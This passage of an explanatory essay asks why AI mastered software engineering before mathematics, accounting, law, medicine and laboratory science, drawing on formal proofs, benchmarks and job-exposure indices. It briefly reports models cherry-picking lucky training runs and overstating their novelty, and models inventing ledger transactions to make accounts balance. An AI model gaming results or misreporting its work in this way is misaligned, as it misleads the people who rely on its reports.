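The proofs cover 239 harnesses and every input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They run to about 180 million lines, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody could review that much text, but nobody needs to, because a checker verifies the proofs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction*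 that proofs suit language models because the checker rejects anything a model makes up and the model has to try again. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a security flaw in libexpat, a library for reading a common type of data file.

The guarantee is narrow. *Pre-QED* shows that each proof covers only one way of using a library, so the proof can be correct while the library still has bugs. The invoicing program could also be proven never to crash and still mark invoices as overdue too early.

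Someone therefore has to state what a program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, writing the specification and choosing the assumptions becomes the difficult part. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, but a Google DeepMind project supports their point. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, which is a lot to read but only 1/250 the length of the proof.

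Software is unusually well suited to this approach because each instruction has an exact meaning that can be expressed mathematically, whereas the meaning of a lease depends partly on what a judge would consider reasonable.

### Why is AI research harder?

Models have been much weaker at original AI research than at the engineering it requires, even though AI researchers work almost entirely with software and can delete a failed experiment. Working on a computer and being able to undo mistakes are therefore not enough to explain why software engineering came first.

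Epoch AI tested whether two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model could use 3,000 hours of AI chip time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, most of which seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

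Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which let them pick out lucky results, and they exaggerated how new their methods were. A person would therefore have to check the work carefully before using it.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

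Slow and noisy checking probably explains part of the difference. If testing one idea takes 30 chip-hours, 3,000 chip-hours are enough for 100 tests, and when two methods are similar, one can score higher by luck. The agent fixing the invoicing program could run its full set of tests 100 times in just over an hour and get the same result each time. Decisions about which ideas deserve an experiment are even harder to check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

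Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Epoch AI's task had a numerical score, and two newer models that already seemed to know the published method still failed to match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out. They add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Ordinary work at a research organisation can also be difficult for AI. Epoch AI's Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees.

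AI can speed up research a great deal without doing the original part. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But the estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's results. If engineering took up 60% of a project and AI made it six times as fast, the project would take half as long even if AI contributed no ideas.

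### Other reasons for software's lead

Software engineering has several advantages besides quick tests and easy undoing, and some of them could explain its lead equally well.

The enormous amount of public code probably explains much of software's early start, because models could learn to write useful code by imitating it before they practised much against tests. This overlaps with the explanation that software is digital, since saved examples are part of what makes digital work easy to learn. Huge numbers of court decisions, medical papers and novels are also public, but code may be more useful because a repository shows how people corrected their mistakes as well as the finished product.

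Programmers are also numerous and well paid, so a tool that saves each of them an hour a day is worth a lot of money. This helps explain why companies invest in such tools, but high pay alone doesn't explain why software engineering came first, since surgeons and corporate lawyers are well paid too.

Most people who build AI tools are programmers. They can try a new tool on their own work and fix its faults the same day, while someone building a tool for nurses has to find nurses willing to test it. Programmers are also better prepared than most people to install an unfinished product and put up with its problems. These advantages may explain a good part of software's large share of agent use.

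AI companies have a further motive to automate software engineering, because better programming agents speed up their own work. This could reverse part of the argument, since software may have the best training environments partly because AI companies chose to pay for them. If they had wanted to automate accounting first, accounting might have excellent environments today.

AI research helps test these explanations because it shares most of software engineering's advantages. Its workers are very well paid, build the tools themselves, and publish a lot of papers and code, and their employers are very eager to automate the work. If these advantages were sufficient, models should be nearly as good at original research as at engineering. The comparison is imperfect, however, because original research is also harder for people, and far fewer can do it well.

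A better comparison would stay within programming. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same exercises in a popular language and a rare one. In each language, one copy would practise with automated tests and another with a model judging its code. If the amount of public code matters most, the copies trained in the rare language should remain far behind, even with tests. If checking matters most, tests should bring the rare-language copy close to the popular-language one, and the copies judged by a model should improve less in both languages.

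Spending records could show whether software came first because AI companies put more effort into it. If a million dollars of training improved a model's legal work as much as its programming, software's lead would mostly reflect where the companies chose to spend. If the same money improved legal work much less, the cause would have to be the work itself or what the models had already learned about it. The companies have these figures but rarely publish them.

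Comparing countries would help show whether programmers' high pay explains why software came first. A programming agent costs about the same everywhere, while programmers' pay varies several-fold. If firms in low-wage countries delegated as much programming to agents as firms elsewhere, high pay would be a poor explanation.

Researchers could use the new security proofs to study deployment by comparing the 123 proved libraries with similar ones that have no proofs but use the same languages and tools. Maintainers of the proved libraries could run the proof checker on every AI-written change and know at once whether it had introduced a crash that the proof rules out. If they began to merge many more AI-written changes than the maintainers of the other libraries did, the better check would be the most likely reason.

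## How do mathematics, accounting, law, medicine and laboratory science compare?

Software engineering would rate high on all four features. Other professions are more mixed. These are rough ratings for each field's typical work, and single tasks can differ a lot from them:

| Field | Verification speed | Simulation fidelity | Reversibility | Digital work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | High: a computer can check a formal proof | High: practice problems are real mathematics | High: a failed proof costs only time | High: definitions, papers and proofs are all text |
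| **Accounting** | Mixed: a ledger balances or it doesn't, but a fraud can stay hidden for years | Medium: invented invoices are realistic, invented fraudsters less so | Medium: entries are easy to correct, published accounts are not | High: nearly everything except stock and conversations is on file |
| **Law** | Low: disputes take years, and most settle | Medium: documents are easy to imitate, opponents and judges are not | Medium: drafts are easy to change, settlements are not | Medium: case files are digital, but clients' wishes often are not |
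| **Medicine** | Mixed: a biopsy can confirm a scan in days, but a treatment may take years to judge | Low: no simulator reliably predicts how a patient will respond | Low: a wrong treatment can injure or kill | Medium: scans and charts are files, examinations and operations are physical |
| **Laboratory science** | Low: experiments take days, and clinical trials take years | Low: cells and materials behave in ways nobody can yet calculate | Medium: a failed experiment wastes materials, but a failed drug can harm volunteers | Medium: analysis is digital, bench work is not |

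Dario Amodei made an early version of this comparison in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asked how much faster a field would move with more intelligence, and listed five things that might hold it back: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans such as laws, and the laws of physics. Even a very intelligent biologist has to wait for cells to grow, whereas a mathematician can look for a proof without waiting for experiments or getting permission. Amodei's list therefore suggested that mathematics would progress quickly, and it did in 2026.

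### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians choose questions, look for proofs, check them and explain them. AI can now do much of the proving and checking, largely because of proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written in a precise formal language.

The recent results use a proof assistant called Lean. *AIProver* (2026) explains that Lean represents a theorem as a type, which describes a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice a whole number, so the theorem describes a procedure that takes any two even numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, and returns a whole number whose double is their sum. The proof returns *k* + *m*, along with the algebra showing that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a definition, a rule of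 logic or an earlier theorem. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but Lean will not count the proof as complete.

As with the security proofs for software, only the checker has to be right. Users don't have to rely on Lean's own checker, because Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), points out that they can export a proof and run it through checkers that other people have written in other programming languages.

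This makes formal mathematics an excellent place to train a model. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematics, compares it to a reinforcement-learning environment "with the compiler as an incorruptible referee". The comparison is fair as long as the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows a version that looks correct but covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a careless definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one that Lean will certify.

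For any AI-written proof, Buzzard therefore asks whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean, which has had at least one serious bug.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. The Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper, for example, gives a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

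### The results of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

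The same day, a human author's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis appeared. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

Alpöge's proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work, according to a *Quanta* account that Torres cites. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began the search in an easier setting, then moved it to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end. Understanding the proof will take much longer than checking it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code.

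The proof that settled the invariant subspace problem is tiny by comparison. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. If you spin a globe, most points move, but every point on the axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, a geometric space that can have infinitely many dimensions, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample, credited to an internal Claude model, in a paper that the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* puts at five pages. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof for *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and three independent checkers passed it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement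 is about Hilbert spaces, which mattered because counterexamples already existed for a broader class, Banach spaces.

A third result shows that a correct proof can be important in theory and have no direct use. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was, roughly, that the running time of any method must grow exponentially with *n*. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. The site that hosts the paper labels it as mostly AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts".

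OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm won't help anyone solve problems faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. He also checked the Lean statement and found it correct.

AI has also become very good at translating old proofs into Lean. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its proof takes up about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math says its staff directed dozens of AI agents to turn the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 notable departures from the published record, involving problems that had remained through decades of human review. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced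 Group Theorem, for which the team had to find another route, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

The Riemann hypothesis was easier to certify in one respect, because its statement was already in a trusted library. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard writes that he has not met anyone who has checked them all carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false, and then the agents could not have proved it.

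### Why mathematics did not come before software

Models became able to do research mathematics in 2026, according to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026). Programming agents were already in wide use by then. The four features alone would predict that AI would master mathematics first, because mathematics rates at least as high as software engineering in every column and a proof checker is far more reliable than a set of tests.

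One likely reason is that most bug fixes are much easier than open problems, and a model learns nothing from even a perfect checker on a problem it never solves. Another is the shortage of examples. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reckons that Alpöge's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Models had far more code from ordinary software to learn from, and companies were willing to pay much more for help with it.

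### What is left for mathematicians?

Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to keep formulating and ranking questions, interpreting what AI finds, and teaching. They concede that AI may eventually get better at choosing questions too, but argue that the purpose of mathematics is to expand human understanding, and that more theorems alone won't do that. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) says more bluntly that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories is "bound to be disappointed".

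These positions are compatible, because even if a model learns to write a clearer explanation of the Riemann proof than any person could, somebody still has to read it for people to understand the proof. It is much less certain that universities will pay as many people to do that.

Building the formal library also involves judgement. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a hasty one would more likely do lasting damage. Lean can check whether a definition is valid, but not whether it is the one other mathematicians will want to build on.

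Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that 9% had become more likely to stay, and that 77% felt less motivated to do research while 10% felt more motivated. Participation was voluntary, so unhappy people may have been more likely to respond. But almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release and the later Riemann proof, so the survey may also understate current discouragement.

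Among survey respondents who described how they used AI, 85% searched the literature with it, 68% looked for errors and 54% proved particular results, but only 13% generated complete proofs, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. Some respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work because they feared a colleague would give the problem to a model and finish first.

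### Accounting: the books balance, but are they true?

Accountants record transactions, reconcile accounts, estimate uncertain amounts and audit other people's figures. Recording and reconciling are almost as easy to check as software. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) found that accountants who used generative AI finished monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and spent about 8.5% less of their time on routine data entry. Firms that adopt AI early may be better run anyway, so AI may not be the only cause of these differences.

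Even a reconciliation is a weaker check than it looks. In *Can LLMs Do Accounting?* (2025), the accounting company Penrose had models keep the books of a real business month by month. The best ones did well at first, but small errors carried over, and by the end of the year some balances were off by more than 15%. When the totals didn't match, models sometimes added unrelated transactions to make them match. Today's models are much better, but the weakness lies partly in the check, because a ledger with two errors that cancel out still balances.

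Estimates are the main obstacle to automating accounting. Suppose 100 customers owe a firm money, and its accountant expects 3% of them never to pay. A year later, 5% have not paid. If the 3% was right and the customers are independent of one another, there is still about an 18% chance that five or more will default, so the result hardly shows whether the accountant misjudged the risk. A model learning from such outcomes would need a great many, and the economy might change before it had them.

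Fraud is harder still to detect, because someone is trying to defeat the check. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024* found that a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and that external audits uncovered only 3% of cases, while tip-offs uncovered 43%. Some frauds last much longer. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and the same firm had audited it for about a decade.

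These figures make the profession look better than it is, because they leave out undiscovered fraud. They also suggest that AI has a modest standard to beat. A model can read every transaction, while an auditor usually checks a sample. But the model lacks a reliable set of honest and dishonest accounts to learn from, because some companies with clean records have committed fraud that nobody has found.

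### Law: documents and disputes

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for the relevant ones. Law rates low for verification speed, but this task is an exception, and lawyers handed much of it to software well before language models arrived. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*, showed that lawyers could get better results by labelling some documents and letting software classify the rest than by having people review them all. On average, people read 1.9% of the documents.

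Sampling makes this possible. If the software sets aside 900,000 documents as irrelevant, a lawyer can read 2,000 of them at random. If four turn out to be relevant, the software has probably missed around 1,800 in all, and the two sides can argue about whether that is acceptable. Lawyers' own impressions are a poor substitute for sampling. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, lawyers searching 40,000 documents thought they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant ones, but they had found about a fifth.

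There is no equivalent check for advice on whether to sue. If a lawyer gives a client a 70% chance of winning and the client loses, the lawyer may still have been right. It would take roughly 170 similar cases to tell reliably whether the lawyer's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time or only 60%. Few lawyers handle that many comparable cases, and most disputes settle before a court rules on them.

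Human lawyers seem to learn little from this feedback either. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers what minimum result they would consider a success in a pending case, and how likely they were to achieve it. The result fell short of that minimum in 44% of the cases. The lawyers were generally overconfident, and the experienced ones were no better at judging their chances. A model trained on thousands of case files might well predict results better than they do, because it could learn from far more outcomes than anyone sees in a career.

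Past cases are a less reliable guide to legal strategy because the other side reacts. A model could learn from old cases that a low first offer usually brings a quick settlement. But once many firms' models make low first offers, opponents will learn to refuse them, and the old cases will no longer predict how opponents respond.

AI in law is held back much more by the lack of trustworthy outcomes to learn from than by access to documents. Lawyers still use AI without checking its work, as the many invented citations show. Law's low rating for verification seems to mean that AI will do some legal work badly for longer, but not necessarily that lawyers will wait to use it.

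### Medicine: reading the scan and treating the patient

Some of the best evidence on AI in real care comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Those that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and detected about 29% more cancers.

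More detections are not always better, since some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. To check whether the AI procedure missed dangerous cancers, the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Random variation could easily produce a gap of 11, so the trial is good evidence that the AI procedure was no worse, but only weak evidence that it was better.

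The first women had joined the trial in 2021. It took nearly five years to produce an answer, whereas a developer fixing a bug gets one in under a minute. By then the software was several generations old. A hospital that wants equally good evidence about this year's model will have to wait until about 2031.

Medicine has the lowest rating for reversibility, yet AI already does part of radiologists' work because reading a scan doesn't lead directly to anything irreversible. A radiologist still looked at every image in the trial, and a suspicious image leads to more tests before anyone operates.

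Treatment decisions lack this protection and are harder to judge. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. But there was no statistically significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better, which was 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other.

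Most people who visit a clinic get better anyway, so a real reduction in errors might barely show up in such a survey. The study, which OpenAI ran with the clinics' owner, is therefore better evidence of doctors' opinions of the treatment than of patients' health. The AI also only advised clinicians, who made every decision, so the study provides little evidence of what would happen if the model prescribed drugs itself.

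### Laboratory science: waiting for the experiment

Scientists read papers, form hypotheses, run experiments and analyse the results. Only the experiments require a laboratory, but all the other steps depend on them.

Automated laboratories, in which robots handle the materials and software chooses what to try next, help with part of the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for one such laboratory to find cheaper ways to make a protein outside living cells. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of the protein fell by 40%. But there were only six rounds of testing, because robots can test more mixtures in each round but can't speed up the chemistry. People also still had to prepare and load the materials.

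A robot laboratory also needs a good way to check its results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a system in Berkeley had made 41 new materials in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the system had discovered no new materials. The human specialists who did this review criticized, among other things, the automatic analysis of the X-ray measurements, which they found unreliable.

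Searching existing data is much faster than experimenting. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Several weeks later, nobody knew yet what the enzymes do. The search could run entirely on computers, but finding out what the enzymes do requires experiments.

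The discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had a larger role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Settling the dispute would take records of what the agents received and what people told them to look for, rather than experiments on the enzymes.

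Drugs face the longest wait because they must be tested in people after the laboratory work. Amodei predicted in 2024 that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He acknowledged that clinical trials are slow, but argued that this is partly because most drugs barely work. Calculations of trial size support this. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to detect a drug that cuts deaths from 20% to 18%, but only about 200 if the drug cuts deaths to 10%. More effective drugs would therefore need much smaller trials, which are quicker to fill.

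Two years later, AI has sped up the parts of biology that run on a computer far more than the parts that involve patients. A better drug can be tested on fewer volunteers, but it can't shorten the follow-up. A trial that checks whether patients are still well after five years will take at least five years, however good the model that designed the drug.

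## Do rankings, tests and job data follow the predicted order?

With only five professions to compare, one can easily choose ratings that fit what has already happened. A better approach is to rank every occupation by how easily AI could learn it, then compare the ranking with test results and employment. Tomei and Klein Teeselink built such a ranking, the RL Feasibility Index, from the 17,951 tasks in O\*NET.

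### How the index works

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave valid scores to all but 58 of the tasks. It first decided whether each task requires a physical body. Tasks that do, 43.9% of those scored, get zero. The others get a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions:

| Dimension | A high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 |
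| Simulation | Developers can copy the setting cheaply and accurately | 5.6 |
| Observability | The necessary information is on record | 5.8 |
| Variability | One case is much like the next | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task needs few decisions in a row | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task without a graphical screen | 6.6 |
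| Tangible output | There is a finished product to grade | 6.6 |

If *m* is the mean of a task's eight scores, its index is

*100 × (m − 1) / 9*

If checking time sheets scores 9, 8, 8, 7, 8, 9, 8 and 9, the mean is 8.25 and the index is about 81. An occupation's score is the average index of its tasks, weighted by importance. A job with two equally important tasks, a physical one with an index of 0 and another with an index of 60, therefore scores 30.

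Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Tax preparers are also in the top ten, at 70.9. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical occupations average 56.1, office support 53.2, business and finance 50.4, and construction 7.6.

The index's ranking resembles the order the four features predict, as expected, because Gemini's instructions included the premise that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with verifiable outcomes and settings that a computer can simulate. The index therefore applies the theory to the whole economy but can't confirm it. Tomei and Klein Teeselink list a comparison with actual automation as a next step. They say the index identifies where developers can use reinforcement learning, while wages and investment determine when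 they will.

The index is highest for mid-level positions, averaging 42.9, compared with 37.0 for entry-level positions and 34.2 for executives. Every accountant gets the same score whatever their rank, so the index can't show whether an experienced accountant's tasks are easier to learn than a trainee's. The peak only shows that occupations with many mid-level posts tend to score higher.

### Why plant operators rise and chief executives fall

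The most widely cited exposure measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality, and found that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. Their measure has three versions, which differ in how much credit a task gets if the model would need extra software. Tomei and Klein Teeselink calculated how closely each version agrees with their own index across occupations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

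| Credit if the model needs extra software | All tasks | Non-physical tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| Half | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| Full | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| Half, with people doing the rating | 0.854 | −0.102 |

Most researchers use the half-credit version, in which the two measures have a correlation of 0.912. Much of this agreement comes from physical tasks, which both measures rate low. Among non-physical tasks the correlation is 0.379, so each measure accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. The full-credit correlation probably disappears because nearly every digital task gets the maximum score, which leaves little variation to compare.

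Power plant operators, gas plant operators and railway conductors score high on the RL index but low on general exposure. They write little, so a chatbot wouldn't save them much time. But they choose from a limited set of actions, and instruments quickly show the results, which makes their work well suited to training AI by reinforcement learning.

Chief executives, by contrast, rank lower on RL scores than on general exposure. A language model can speed up much of their reading and writing, but people disagree about whether a strategy is good, and nobody can simulate a company and its competitors accurately. Microbiologists also fall, partly because their physical laboratory work scores zero. When physical tasks are excluded, editors, writers and physicists are among those with high general exposure and low RL scores.

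The two measures disagree about a fairly small part of the workforce. About 3.3% of the positions studied are in occupations above the median on the RL index but below it on general exposure, and 5.4% are in occupations with the opposite pattern. The first group earns about $76,000 a year on average, compared with $123,000 for the second, so a government that used only the older general exposure measure could overlook some of the lower-paid workers at risk.

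Other researchers have used different evidence. Webb (2020) compared the text of AI patents with job descriptions, and Felten, Raj and Seamans linked progress in AI to the human abilities each occupation uses. More recent measures count what people ask AI systems to do. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock rated tasks for their suitability for machine learning in 2018, so asking what AI can learn isn't entirely new, though the focus on reinforcement learning is new.

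### Problems with the score

Averaging the eight scores can hide an obstacle that would stop training altogether. A task that scores 10 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification has a mean of 8.875 and an index of 87.5, higher than the 77.8 for a task that scores 8 on everything. Yet a model practising the first task would have no trustworthy score to learn from. Using the lowest score instead would give the first task an index of zero, which may be too harsh, because developers can sometimes work around a weak check. Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight the dimensions equally because they think none dominates once a task has passed the physical screen, but the evidence on faulty checkers suggests that verification deserves more weight than, say, tool access.

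Mental health counsellors also score above the median, which seems odd because Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the outcomes of psychotherapy as an example of contested judgement. But counsellors score only 5 to 7 points above the median, which is low because so many occupations consist largely of physical tasks, so a job can exceed it just by being done in conversation or on paper.

The index mostly measures whether a model could be trained to do a job. It covers very little of what determines whether the model would be deployed, and it leaves out reversibility. Air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators, for example, score above the median. Their work has quick feedback and good simulators, so a model might learn it well. But a collision can't be undone, so the case for letting a model do the job is much weaker than the case for training it.

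The physical screen is also crude, since a score of zero only means that a task needs a body. Anthropic estimates that each year robots become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before, and that about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. Developers can also train robots in simulations. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated test of two-armed robots, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

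Even with better scoring, the features' effects would be hard to separate because the features tend to vary together. One common factor accounts for 69% of the variation among the eight dimensions. When two features have a correlation of 0.8, separating their effects takes about 2.8 times as much data as it would if they were unrelated. The index's 10,045 non-physical tasks might be enough if anyone knew how far AI had taken over each one, but payroll records count jobs, not tasks. The overlap does make the averaging problem less serious in practice, because few tasks score 10 on almost everything and 1 on verification.

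All the scores come from language models. Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the three models' occupation scores correlated at 0.965 to 0.971. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, but it could still be wrong, because all three models followed the same instructions and may make the same mistakes about unfamiliar jobs. The older measure is less stable. When Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) applied its instructions with three models, the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

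### Are time horizons longest where checking is easy?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended its measure of time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, beyond software. In mid-2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons grew exponentially and rapidly in most areas, but more slowly in self-driving, where they doubled less than once a year.

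The slow progress in driving fits the prediction, since driving is physical and mistakes can kill. The short horizons for computer use fit less well. A script can check whether an agent has renamed a file or changed a setting, and a developer can easily reset a virtual desktop. By the four features alone, computer use should have been one of the first things AI learned.

Later results fit the theory better. As the section on digital work described, agents now score around 90% on short desktop tasks and fully complete up to 41.7% of newer tasks that take a person about 1.6 hours, which suggests a horizon of around an hour. That would be up from only a few minutes in 2025, though still far below the 12 hours METR measured for software in February 2026. Easy checking seems to have helped models improve quickly once developers worked on these tasks, but it didn't make them good at the tasks from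 the start.

METR's comparison relied on existing benchmarks, nearly all of which have answers that a program can score. This is a serious limitation here because comparing mathematics contests with science questions, which both have answer keys, can't show what happens in work with no automatic check.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of ordinary work. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. Progress was mostly gradual and spread across many kinds of task. There was little sign of some groups of tasks jumping suddenly while others stood still, as would be expected if AI mastered one narrow kind of task at a time.

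This counts against a strict version of the theory, in which AI improves at checkable tasks and hardly at all at others. It fits the idea that skills transfer, or that models get better at everything as they grow. But a gradual rise can still be faster for some tasks than for others. Every task in the study also involved text that a language model could handle, so the results don't cover the differences between digital and physical work that separate the top of the RL index from the bottom.

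### Can AI complete a freelancer's project?

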